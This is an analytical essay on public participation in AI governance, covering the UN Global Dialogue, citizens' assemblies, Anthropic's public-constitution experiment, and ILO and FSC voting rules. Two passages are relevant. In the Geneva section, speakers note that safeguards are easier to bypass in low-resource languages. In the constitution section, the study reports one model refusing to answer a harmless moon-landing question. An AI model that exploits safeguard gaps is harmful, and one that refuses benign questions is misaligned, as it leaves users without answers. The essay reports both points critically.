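Before the meeting, the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent six months consulting governments and other groups and received more than 1,500 written submissions. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), who work for the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. They praise the co-chairs for also asking how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing meetings.

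Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means building the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to develop and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

The co-chairs' summary of the discussions names four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
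- Unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life cycle of AI.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Capacity, the governments' first choice, appears in the first two of the four areas. Safety, the first choice of most other groups, has no area of its own and appears only in a mention of risks and the protection of children. The co-chairs were reporting where people agreed, and it is easier to agree that poor countries need computers than on when a lab should stop, so this doesn't prove that they favoured governments. But a reader who saw only the four areas would not guess that most non-governmental groups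 had put safety first.

One speaker's requests show how hard it is to trace influence. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, records that on the last afternoon a panellist who cited the Global Network Initiative's work asked for AI bodies to follow the São Paulo guidelines, which are recommendations for processes that involve many kinds of participant. He also wanted international human rights law to be the common framework and the communities at highest risk to help set priorities.

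| Request | Closest match in the four areas |
|---|---|
| Follow the São Paulo guidelines | "Multistakeholder engagement", without the guidelines |
| Use human rights law as the common framework | Human rights throughout the life cycle, without a reference to law |
| Let the communities at highest risk help set priorities | None |

Even the second match may not be due to him, because "respect for and protection and promotion of human rights" was already on the list of topics in the 2025 resolution. The phrase "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" in the first area of convergence also comes word for word from the resolution. The Assembly had chosen the word "linguistic" before the consultations began, so its appearance doesn't show that the researcher's comments on English-only tests had any effect.

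Several civil society coalitions made a narrower request in a joint text, which the Global Network Initiative published as the *Civil Society Read Out Report*. They wanted the summary of the theme on AI divides to reaffirm the mandate of the UN human rights office, so that the office could continue to tie the Dialogue to human rights standards. The four areas of convergence do not mention the office. The summary also covers the discussions, so the request may appear elsewhere in it, but a mention alone would not show whether the co-chairs accepted the request or why.

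Standards committees at ISO and the IEC have to record how they handled each comment on a draft. The co-chairs could have done something similar by grouping the 1,500 submissions under perhaps 30 requests and stating what happened to each request. That would have taken some work, but the panellist would have learned whether anyone had considered his third request.

### Who could not come

The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records the same complaint from a meeting held the day after the Dialogue. Several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants asked how the organisers selected contributors and what they did with the submissions. They also said that overlapping and scattered meetings made it hard to follow the discussions that mattered.

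López acknowledged at that meeting that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. She thought the regional consultations had worked especially well for this reason. She urged the organisations present to bring those groups next time.

Money is another obstacle because the resolution provides no travel budget. It encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to pay for participants from developing countries through voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Tammsaar mentioned efforts to finance people who could not otherwise travel, and acknowledged criticism that the meeting had not accommodated every member state. Disclosure is useful because an AI lab that pays for a charity's travel may hope the charity will criticise it less. A fixed fund in the UN budget would avoid this problem, but the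 Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue within existing resources.

Written submissions were much cheaper, which may explain why Asia and Africa were so well represented in them. A webcast also let people watch from home. But a charity that sends a four-page submission and watches the webcast has less chance to answer a minister who misunderstands its point, or to speak with him informally. *Pathways to inclusion*, a policy brief from the ethics organisation Globethics, draws on a survey, focus groups and interviews with civil society groups in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and Asia, and finds that these groups are underrepresented where critical decisions about AI are made.

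The published criticism probably understates these barriers. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 70 of the 180 people who attended the wider programme on 8 July came from civil society, but all 180 had managed to get to Geneva. In one session there, speakers took up a version of the researcher's point, explaining that users can get round a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data, and that common safety tests miss the resulting harm. People who speak those languages are best placed to demonstrate this, but many live far from Geneva.

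### A seat at which table?

Guterres opened the meeting by saying that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table". The ITU went further in its press release, promising every government an "equal seat" and developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". Both claims are accurate about who was invited, since every UN member could come to Geneva, while the first AI summits were for a selected group.

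But a seat usually matters because of what the people at the table decide. Governments, companies and charities all took part in the discussions in Geneva, but they made no decisions there, and the only outcome was a text by two ambassadors. States had decision seats in the General Assembly, where they created the Dialogue and appointed the panel.

The Dialogue makes no rules, but it can be defended as a way for countries without labs to be heard. Such a country has little influence over labs' safety policies or the EU's code, and may lack the experts to work on technical standards. In Geneva it could at least tell the countries with labs, in public, how their products affect its people. Everyone there had access to the same scientific report. According to Tanner and colleagues, some participants in a later discussion among policy experts saw the meeting as the first genuine opportunity for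 governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found it abstract. One suggested that the UN could act like the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing institutions without writing new rules.

A government that speaks for its country can also leave out many of its people. Aneja and Gupta object that the Dialogue treats wider access to AI as good in itself and pays too little attention to who profits from it. But governments ranked capacity-building first. Besson's theory treats a state as the agent of its people, so one could reply that ministers from poorer countries know what their countries need. Aneja and Gupta would answer that countries have internal hierarchies too, and that a minister who wants data centres may not speak for the village next to one. The submissions cannot settle this, but governments and other groups had different priorities,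 which is a good reason to hear both.

Their criticism of the Dialogue's powers is harder to act on. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and that the UN should now work towards mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable limits. The Dialogue has no authority to adopt either. It could more easily follow their other advice to create formal ways for evidence from communities to inform its priorities and findings, and to give regional meetings a lasting role and their own funding.

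Aneja and Gupta also count the absence of the United States against the Dialogue. The United States did send a delegation, and a White House adviser gave a speech about adoption and economic growth. But the delegation was lower-level, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, considers the body illegitimate. The Dialogue's universal membership is worth less when the members with the most power to change things take little interest in it.

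### States still decide

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) studied such forums before the Dialogue existed and found that many kinds of participant now take part, so the hierarchy between states and others can seem blurred. States nonetheless remain the decisive actors in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments.

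Resolution 79/325 mostly fits this description. States listed the topics in advance and ruled out military AI, so no charity could put it on the agenda. Guterres still called again for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech. Both main co-chairs are ambassadors, though the non-governmental co-chairs for the four themes are a modest exception.

The clearest evidence is in the plans for the second Dialogue, whose co-chairs must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI internationally. These understandings would be the first text that governments agree on through the Dialogue. Other participants can send contributions, which the co-chairs must take into account, but only governments will agree on the text. So charities and companies, which took part alongside governments when there was no text to agree on, will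 have a lesser role once there is one. As in Strasbourg, there is a case for leaving the decision to governments, but that does not justify hiding the drafts from everyone else.

Some experts want a much stronger UN role. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a system centred on the UN, with clear responsibilities and real authority. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group that produced the report for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, and the contributors are mostly Chinese companies, universities and public bodies. The report deals separately with fair representation of countries and with the roles of companies, researchers and others, but it bases the system on multilateralism, which again puts states at the centre. The more authority such a system had, the more it would matter whether anyone could review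 how it reached its decisions. The 2025 resolution provides for one review, which the General Assembly will carry out itself.

### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's next annual report will inform the discussion. The panel also plans briefs on child safety, the environment and how well different governance instruments work.

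The common understandings will then inform the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. At that review, states may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. The resolution schedules no Dialogue after New York, but the panel members' terms run until February 2029.

The resolution does not specify whether a single government can block the common understandings or whether outsiders may attend the consultations. The co-chairs could publish drafts and answer the main objections without asking the Assembly for new powers. Charities from poorer countries will still have to raise the money to travel, and many of their staff will need a visa from a government that voted against the panel.

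## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI rules

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the wider population. Unlike everyone who spoke at the UN Dialogue, the members do not represent a government or an organisation. They hear from and question experts, discuss the subject over several days and agree on recommendations. They hold no decision seat, because somebody else decides what to do with the recommendations.

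In an open consultation, participants select themselves. The European Commission runs open consultations as well as citizens' panels. According to its *Share your views and help shape EU policies*, anyone can post and vote on ideas in its online debates, while each panel brings together 150 people to work on one theme. For the latest panel, recruiters went door to door in randomly chosen places in all 27 member states, and interested residents entered a draw, according to the Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. People can say no at the door, so the panel isn't a perfect sample, but nobody gets a place by being keen or well organised.

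Organisers of a hearing for organised groups choose people for what they know or whom they represent. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of this kind with 99 people. The assembly's report recommended a citizens' assembly. The researcher from the digital-rights charity would be well suited to such a hearing. At a citizens' assembly she could only be a witness, explaining the problem with English-only tests and leaving the members to decide whether it matters.

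### The proposal for a citizens' track

A coalition of charities and academics wants global AI governance to have a permanent "citizens' track". In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) set out its proposal to the Dialogue's co-chairs. Communities around the world would hold their own discussions on AI, and a transnational assembly would work on the questions that need a global answer. Their findings would reach the Dialogue through "docking points", such as a chance to comment on the agenda beforehand and a slot on the main programme. Afterwards, the track would record how public input had shaped the discussions and report back to the participants.

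Davies also suggests letting members of local assemblies question experts at the Dialogue by live video. The idea is based on the People's Panel on AI, held alongside the Bletchley summit in 2023. Over four days, members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance watched webcasts from the summit, questioned experts who had been there and wrote recommendations. Because the panel was a side event, its members had no formal route to the governments at the summit.

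Davies's best example of influence comes from schools. In 2025 the British education department commissioned a discussion of generative AI, which teachers ran in their own classrooms with a shared toolkit. Over six weeks more than 1,000 pupils gave their views, and many stressed their relationship with teachers. Davies, whose organisation, Connected by Data, ran the project, reports that the department changed its standards as a result. Even if he is right about the effect, the department had asked the question and could change the standards itself, while the UN Dialogue has no standards to change.

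The coalition published a white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, on 6 July 2026, the day the Dialogue opened. In it, Davies and three co-authors ask political leaders to commit to docking points, and funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global meetings. They claim that inclusive participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", which is an ambitious claim for a process that neither governments nor companies have to obey.

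Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports that supporters of the track raised doubts at its first planning meeting in March 2026. A main worry was that processes open to many "stakeholders" often empower people with money and specialised knowledge. Some also disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees.

### What happened in the climate talks

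The idea comes from the UN climate conferences. On 20 November 2025, Brazil launched a Citizens' Track for climate as president of that year's conference, COP30. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) announced that ordinary citizens would have "a direct, formal role" in shaping climate policy. The track would connect local community assemblies to a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly.

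The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Why the COP process needs a Citizens' Track* makes a more modest claim, calling the assembly "a first step" towards a formal track, which it still argues for. A launch by the host country doesn't oblige the negotiating governments to read anything, and the presidency passes to another country the following year.

CarbonCopy's *Assemblis’ purpose is to support the Global Mutirão* described a plan for a Global Citizens' Assembly of 150 members, chosen by lottery to represent the whole world. Davies reports that 100 people took part and spent more than 40 hours learning before they made recommendations. The assembly planned to take its recommendations on food and climate to COP31 in Antalya. Such a group can therefore be brought together across languages and continents. How to connect its recommendations to a body that makes decisions remains unsolved, and the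 AI proposal depends on the same connection.

A citizens' assembly on AI would be most useful if it fed into the consultations in which governments are to agree on "common understandings" for the second Dialogue. If it gets ten minutes in New York in May 2027, after governments have settled that text, its members will only be able to comment on it.

### The nearest thing to a transnational assembly on AI

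No transnational citizens' assembly devoted to AI seems to have met in 2025 or 2026. The project page for Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* lists papers, workshops and an exhibition booth, but no assembly. A separate coalition plans a citizens' dialogue on AI in more than 100 countries.

People have discussed AI in many other formats. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) presents a case book of over 80 participatory exercises on AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. The average is roughly 2,500 people per exercise, far more than an assembly can hold, so much of the total presumably comes from lighter forms of participation.

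Two recent assemblies come close to the idea, one because it was transnational and the other because it was about AI.

| | European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience | Citizens' Assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | European Commission | AI centre of the technical university EPFL, with the University of Geneva |
| Dates | September to November 2026 | November 2025 |
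| Members | About 150, from 27 countries | 40, from one region |
| Subject | Democracy, with AI as one theme | AI |
| Result | 23 recommendations | 20 proposals |

The Swiss assembly also drew on a survey of 734 residents, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The assembly's proposals focused on privacy, transparency and human control of AI.

The European panel met in Brussels in September, online in October and in Brussels again in November. Its members discussed AI alongside social media, political transparency, inequality and preparation for crises. Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE* groups technology with reliable information as one of four priority areas. The panel wanted safe online spaces and better media education, so that people can recognise manipulation and benefit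 from new technologies while the risks are managed. Few people would object to these aims, but they don't help a regulator decide which tests a frontier model should pass.

The Commission's first reaction was friendly and vague. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the recommendations will "inform" the Commission's work on democratic resilience, and that Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen thanked the members for "thoughtful and valuable contributions". iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* warns that handing recommendations to the Commission does not in itself create new rules.

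The Commission went a little further with a panel on fairness between generations, which finished in November 2025. According to EU Reporter, the Commission promised to annex the panel's input to its strategy. Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly* confirms that a strategy based on the recommendations followed. An annex lets readers compare what the panel asked for with what the Commission did, but it does not explain any differences.

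### How Anthropic asked the public for a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained its Claude models with written principles that it called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned public input into an alternative constitution and trained a model on it.

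The sample of 1,002 adults was recruited to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not be balanced by race because the survey company's tools did not cover it. The sample also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. A citizens' assembly would have included those people and spent its first day teaching them about AI.

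The participants used Polis, an online tool where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They voted on one another's ideas but did not debate them, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to an assembly.

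The researchers then did most of the writing. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into groups by how they voted, and there turned out to be two. For each statement *s*, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group *g* would agree with it, and multiplied the results:

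GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, even though that would be about three-quarters of all participants, given the group sizes in the experiment. A statement that 90 per cent of each group agrees with scores 0.81. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the model, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

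*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a large group could not simply outvote a small one. But it protected only groups that the software had detected. A serious objection held by only 2 per cent of participants would have had no such protection, because the software would have placed those people in one of the two groups it found.

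Huang and colleagues wanted to keep their own judgement out of the text as far as possible, and they list the places where they could not. *C3AI* (2025), a study of AI constitutions, dropped the "Public" constitution from the principles it collected because researchers had made it by modifying what people wrote. It kept a selection of the original statements instead.

### What changed in the model

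Huang and colleagues trained two models the same way, one on the public constitution and the other on Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad.

The publicly informed model showed less bias than the model with Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. Some answers differed, however. The model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer when asked whether the moon landing was fake, while the other explained why scientists accept that it was real.

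These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so the results don't establish that the model trained on public input behaved as the public wanted. The participants were American, and people outside the United States had no more say in the experiment than in Anthropic's original constitution, which was used for the commercial Claude models at the time.

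In 2022 and 2023, Meta piloted citizens' assemblies and OpenAI funded research into democratic ways of governing AI. None of this gave the public a lasting right to be consulted, and Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy in 2026 without inviting comments.

Some advocates now want far more public consultation. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that AI tools can gather and interpret public opinion on a previously impossible scale, and that companies and governments could use them to regain legitimacy. Rose, who works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, also expects public involvement to ease anxiety and boost adoption. A company that consults people mainly to boost adoption seeks perceived legitimacy, and may be tempted to stop consulting once it has enough.

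*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a more demanding procedure. Organisers would first educate the public about AI, then collect ideas from anyone. Drafters would then write the constitution in private, much as diplomats did in Strasbourg, but the public would afterwards hold a focused deliberation on the text.

### Who chooses the question?

A company can run an orderly consultation and still control everything important. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that the firm decides when to consult and on what, and then judges whether the answers are legitimate and feasible. It can therefore leave out a contentious subject without having to defend that choice. Cohen and Suzor also cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs mostly want quick input on narrow questions and rarely ask the public which problems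 to work on.

In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The statement was useless for training that model, but the person who wrote it may have been telling the company what to build. The other participants never got to vote on that question.

Cohen and Suzor also distrust consensus. Deliberation encourages people to look for common ground, which can hide whom the agreement leaves out. Group-aware consensus has a similar effect because it drops divisive statements, which are often the political ones.

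They conclude that people need both a chance to take part in the consultation and ways to contest decisions from outside it, and they name three conditions for this.

- People must be able to organise, because an individual complaint about one chatbot answer rarely changes a policy. Most existing appeal procedures handle only individual complaints.
- Power must be divided among bodies that can check one another, inside and outside the company, and the people who do the checking need protection from dismissal. Google dismantled an AI ethics board after its employees objected to some of the appointments.
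- Critics need information that the company does not control, for example through independent audits.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, shows how contestation can work. According to Cohen and Suzor, complaints to the department, press reports, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, parliamentary inquiries and finally a royal commission together exposed its errors and illegality. No single channel would have been enough. A well-run citizens' panel on welfare technology might also have found the scheme unfair, but it would have reported to the same government that ran the scheme.

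Formal power to check a company does not always make a body's decisions legitimate, because the body also has to explain them. In late 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned after staff and investors objected. Cohen and Suzor note that the board had failed to give clear and persuasive reasons, which made its decision look arbitrary.

### The people nobody sends

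The best reply to Cohen and Suzor is that contestation favours people who are already organised, and they concede much of this. Campaigning takes time and money, and platforms respond more to groups that bring in revenue. A warehouse worker in Manila who uses a chatbot in Tagalog may belong to no organisation that follows AI, and the Philippine delegate in Geneva may have come to talk about data centres. Neither those organisations nor the delegate is likely to mention her, but a lottery for a citizens' assembly might select her.

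A citizens' assembly also gives its members time to form a view. People who have never thought about AI testing have no opinions on it for a survey to uncover, but they might form some after several days with experts. Because nobody knows in advance who the members will be, a company cannot spend years building relationships with them, as it can with a ministry or a standards committee.

Members of a citizens' assembly do not answer to anyone, so Besson's objection to NGOs also applies to them. An assembly can claim to resemble the public and to reflect what the public would think if it had time to study the subject. That gives its advice some weight but is a weak basis for binding anyone.

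A lottery also does little for small groups that bear a large burden. Davies lists workers who label training data among those missing from global discussions. If one person in 10,000 does such work, a purely random assembly of 100 people would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one. The organisers could reserve places for data workers or call them as witnesses, but the organisers would then be deciding which groups matter, as they do in any stakeholder hearing. These workers probably have more to gain from the right to organise and complain than from an assembly.

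### What a duty to respond would add

A duty to respond would require whoever receives an assembly's recommendations to publish an answer to each one by a fixed date, accepting or rejecting it and giving reasons. The assembly would still have no vote. Standards committees already work under a similar duty.

A duty to answer public recommendations with reasons suits citizens' assemblies because they produce few recommendations. The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue could reasonably say that answering every submission would take months, whereas an official could draft replies to the European panel's 23 recommendations in a week or two. Getting colleagues to agree on the reasons might take longer, but the duty is meant to make them do that.

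The main benefit of requiring the Commission to explain why it rejects a recommendation is that people outside the assembly could challenge its reasons. If it rejected a recommendation to test models in all EU languages as too expensive, a researcher could ask for the figures and a member of the European Parliament could dispute them. At present the Commission can thank the panel and do nothing, which leaves critics no stated reasons to challenge.

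It would also put pressure on the assembly to make specific recommendations. Anyone can reply "we agree" when told that somebody should manage the risks of new technology, but they would have to give a clear yes or no to a recommendation that no lab should release a model before an outside body has tested it in its users' languages.

The weakness is that officials can easily write replies that don't answer the points raised. One remedy would be to bring the assembly members back after six months to say in public which answers they found adequate. They could not overturn a decision, but a minister would have to face 100 people who had read the file. The track Davies proposes could organise this, since it would already follow what happens to public input.

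A duty to respond also works only if whoever must respond has the power to do what the assembly asks. The Commission can propose a law, and a lab can change its tests. The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue can do neither, so their reply could only report which recommendations governments had taken up in their common understandings. Each government would have to give its own reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and many would probably stay silent.

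Labs could accept the duty immediately. Anthropic has already done part of what it requires. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised input and the code behind the public constitution, and explained why they removed statements. But the people who decide what goes into Claude have not responded to that input. A lab that accepts the duty voluntarily can also drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so a lasting duty would have to come from legislators. They could have written one into Article 56 of the AI Act without giving participants a vote on the code of practice.

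## Organisations that give non-governmental members a vote

A few international bodies outside AI go further than a duty to respond and let people who do not represent a government vote on the rules. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), trade unionists and employers vote alongside government delegates. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs a label for wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, gives votes to companies, charities and individuals. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines on testing medicines, treated drug companies as the equals of their regulators until a reform in 2012. In these three organisations a vote can represent an interest, such as labour or conservation, whereas the national bodies that vote on ISO/IEC standards each represent a country.

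### Four votes per country at the ILO

The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, has 187 member states. Under its constitution, each state sends four voting delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote as individuals, so a worker delegate can oppose her own government. Adopting a convention, the ILO's term for a treaty, requires two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

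If every country sent a full delegation and everyone voted, there would be 748 votes. A convention would need 499 of them to pass, so 250 votes against would stop it.

| Group, if united | Votes | Votes it needs from others to adopt | Votes it needs from others to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 374 | 125 | None |
| Employers | 187 | 312 | 63 |
| Workers | 187 | 312 | 63 |
| Employers and workers together | 374 | 125 | None |

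Governments hold half the votes, but even when they all agree, they need a third of the remaining votes to adopt a convention. Employers hold a quarter of the votes and cannot block a convention alone. They would need 63 more votes, which they could get by winning over both delegates of 32 governments.

Employers who abstain to avoid taking sides make it easier for governments to act alone. If every employer abstained, only 561 votes would remain, and the governments' 374 would be exactly two-thirds, enough to adopt a convention even if every worker voted against it.

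Employers and workers help to adopt conventions, but each state still decides whether to ratify them, as with other treaties. This weakens the objection that unelected people are legislating for everyone else, because a union official who votes for a convention cannot impose it on any country, including her own.

### The convention on platform work

In June 2026 the ILO used this procedure to regulate work that people get through apps and websites. Platform companies use algorithms to assign tasks, set pay, judge performance and dismiss people, as The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation* explains. They typically classify their workers as independent contractors, who often fall outside laws on minimum wages, safety and social security.

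The ILO's Governing Body put platform work on the agenda in 2023. In the first round of negotiations, in June 2025, the conference agreed on the new standard's form, basic definitions and scope, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026). It chose a binding convention accompanied by a non-binding recommendation. The second round took two weeks of intense debate. The breakthrough came in the early hours of 11 June 2026, according to INSPIR's *Victory! A Convention to protect platform workers has just been adopted!* (2026). The conference adopted the text the next day.

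The unions' main gain was a binding convention that covers nearly all platform workers. Amanda Brown, vice-chair of the Workers' Group, told delegates that a binding international standard would recognise and protect these workers for the first time. The Nation's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed countries' freedom to decide under their own laws who counts as an employee. The convention contains no presumption of employment, which would have treated platform workers as employees unless the company proved otherwise.

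Governments were divided. Brazil's representative expected the convention to improve the lives of about two million workers in her country. India, Bangladesh and the United States wanted countries to have flexibility in applying it, and the American representative urged "extreme caution" about binding rules for fast-changing parts of the economy. Employers could not have blocked the text alone, but some governments shared their wish for flexibility.

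The ILO adopted its convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that the American and New Zealand government delegates voted against it and the British and Indian ones abstained. The published total does not show how many employers voted in favour. But the two governments probably cast four of the eight votes against, so employers probably cast no more than four.

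Platforms will have to disclose their use of automated decisions and let workers ask a person to review them. Some rights apply whatever a worker's legal status, including the right to organise and the right to a safe workplace. Sources disagree on whether minimum pay is one of them. The National Law Review says it is, but Human Rights Watch reports that governments must guarantee it only to people in an employment relationship and need only consider it for the rest. The ILO's account, quoted by Mondaq, supports Human Rights Watch's reading, because it describes the convention as encouraging adequate pay for workers who are not employees.

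The convention also covers online tasks such as labelling data and moderating content, so it gives workers who label training data for labs some binding protection, at least formally. It takes effect in a country 12 months after that country ratifies it, provided two countries have ratified it.

### Who spoke for workers outside unions?

Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reports that more than 5,700 delegates attended the conference. No more than 748 of them could vote. The ILO's constitution requires governments to choose the worker delegate in agreement with the country's most representative workers' organisations, where these exist. In practice, these are usually the largest union confederations. A freelance data labeller who belongs to no union has no part in choosing the delegate who votes on her behalf.

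Human Rights Watch, which has documented the conditions of platform workers, contributed throughout the drafting but had no vote. The researcher from the digital-rights charity would also have had no vote. She could have argued that workers should be able to appeal in their own language against an automated dismissal, but she would have had to rely on a union delegate to support the proposal.

The convention covers informal workers and people who work online from home, which suggests that the unions did not bargain only for their members. But countries can exclude limited categories of worker if they consult first and give reasons. Jeroen Beirnaert of the International Trade Union Confederation warned that some groups could lose protection this way. Workers without an organisation are the least likely to take part in the consultation, so they are probably the easiest to exclude.

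A government can also choose a friendly union and call it representative. The conference can refuse to admit an improperly chosen delegate, but this takes two-thirds of the votes cast, the same majority needed to adopt a convention. Most delegates would therefore have to care enough about another country's unions to vote for the refusal.

### How a motion passes at the Forest Stewardship Council

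The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) groups its voters by interest instead of by country. Members apply to join an economic, social or environmental chamber, each of which holds a third of the votes. Each chamber splits its votes equally between a northern and a southern sub-chamber, roughly for members from richer and poorer countries respectively. Each of the six sub-chambers therefore has about 16.7 per cent of the total vote, however many members it has.

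Organisations share 90 per cent of a sub-chamber's votes and individuals share the other 10 per cent. In a sub-chamber with 50 organisations and 200 individuals, one organisation would have as much voting weight as 36 individuals. A company therefore has little to gain from enrolling its staff as members to win a vote.

The assembly first looks for consensus, which FSC defines as the absence of sustained opposition, much as ISO and the IEC do. If it has to vote, a motion needs 66.66 per cent of the overall vote, and members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber must take part. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* (2025) also requires consensus between the three chambers. The examples below assume that this means a majority in each chamber. The percentages show support among all the weighted votes in a chamber.

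| | Economic | Social | Environmental | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion A | 55% | 85% | 90% | 76.7% | Passes |
| Motion B | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% | Fails, because overall support is too low |
| Motion C | 10% | 100% | 100% | 70% | Fails, because the economic chamber is against |

As Motion C shows, the chambers prevent charities and unions from imposing a rule on companies, and they also keep companies from weakening a rule without support from the other two chambers.

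The same protection can give a small group a veto. Suppose every northern member of the economic chamber opposes a motion and everyone else supports it. The motion wins 83.3 per cent of the overall vote but fails because the economic chamber is tied at 50 per cent and so has no majority. Members with half of one chamber's voting power could also block all decisions by staying away, because the assembly would not have a quorum.

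FSC (2019) allows one member to vote by proxy for up to five organisations and any number of individuals. A small charity in Cameroon can therefore take part without paying for a flight, but it has to trust whoever casts its vote. Proxies also make boycotts harder and help well-organised groups concentrate votes.

### Equal votes for North and South

The FSC divides voting power equally between northern and southern members, so a motion that all southern members oppose can get no more than 50 per cent of the vote, even if northern members outnumber them ten to one. Most AI processes have relied on travel funds and good intentions to address the imbalance between North and South.

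Some advocates for southern producers remain dissatisfied despite the equal weighting of votes. Until 2022 the FSC generally refused to certify plantations on land cleared of natural forest after November 1994. The Jakarta Post's *Fairness and equality for all in forest management certification* (2022), an opinion piece, argued that this cutoff kept producers in Asia, Africa and South America from joining. It supported a motion to move the cutoff to the end of 2020, on condition that companies repaired environmental and social damage. The argument has some force, because many northern countries had cleared much of their forest long before 1994.

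The complaint also shows a limit of weighted voting. The FSC can give southern members half the votes, but if a rule keeps some southern producers out of the organisation, they cannot vote to change it, because only members can vote.

The FSC changed its policy on cleared forest at its assembly in Bali in October 2022. The campaign group Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting* (2022) calls the decision a cynical reversal of one of the FSC's most important rules to benefit pulp and paper companies. It also accuses the wood industry of organising to veto other vital changes.

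Both descriptions could be true, since a southern producer can also be a large pulp company. Such a company could belong to the same southern economic sub-chamber as a family that owns a few hectares of trees, although they may have little in common. The FSC's weights protect both against northern companies, but they don't protect the family against the pulp company.

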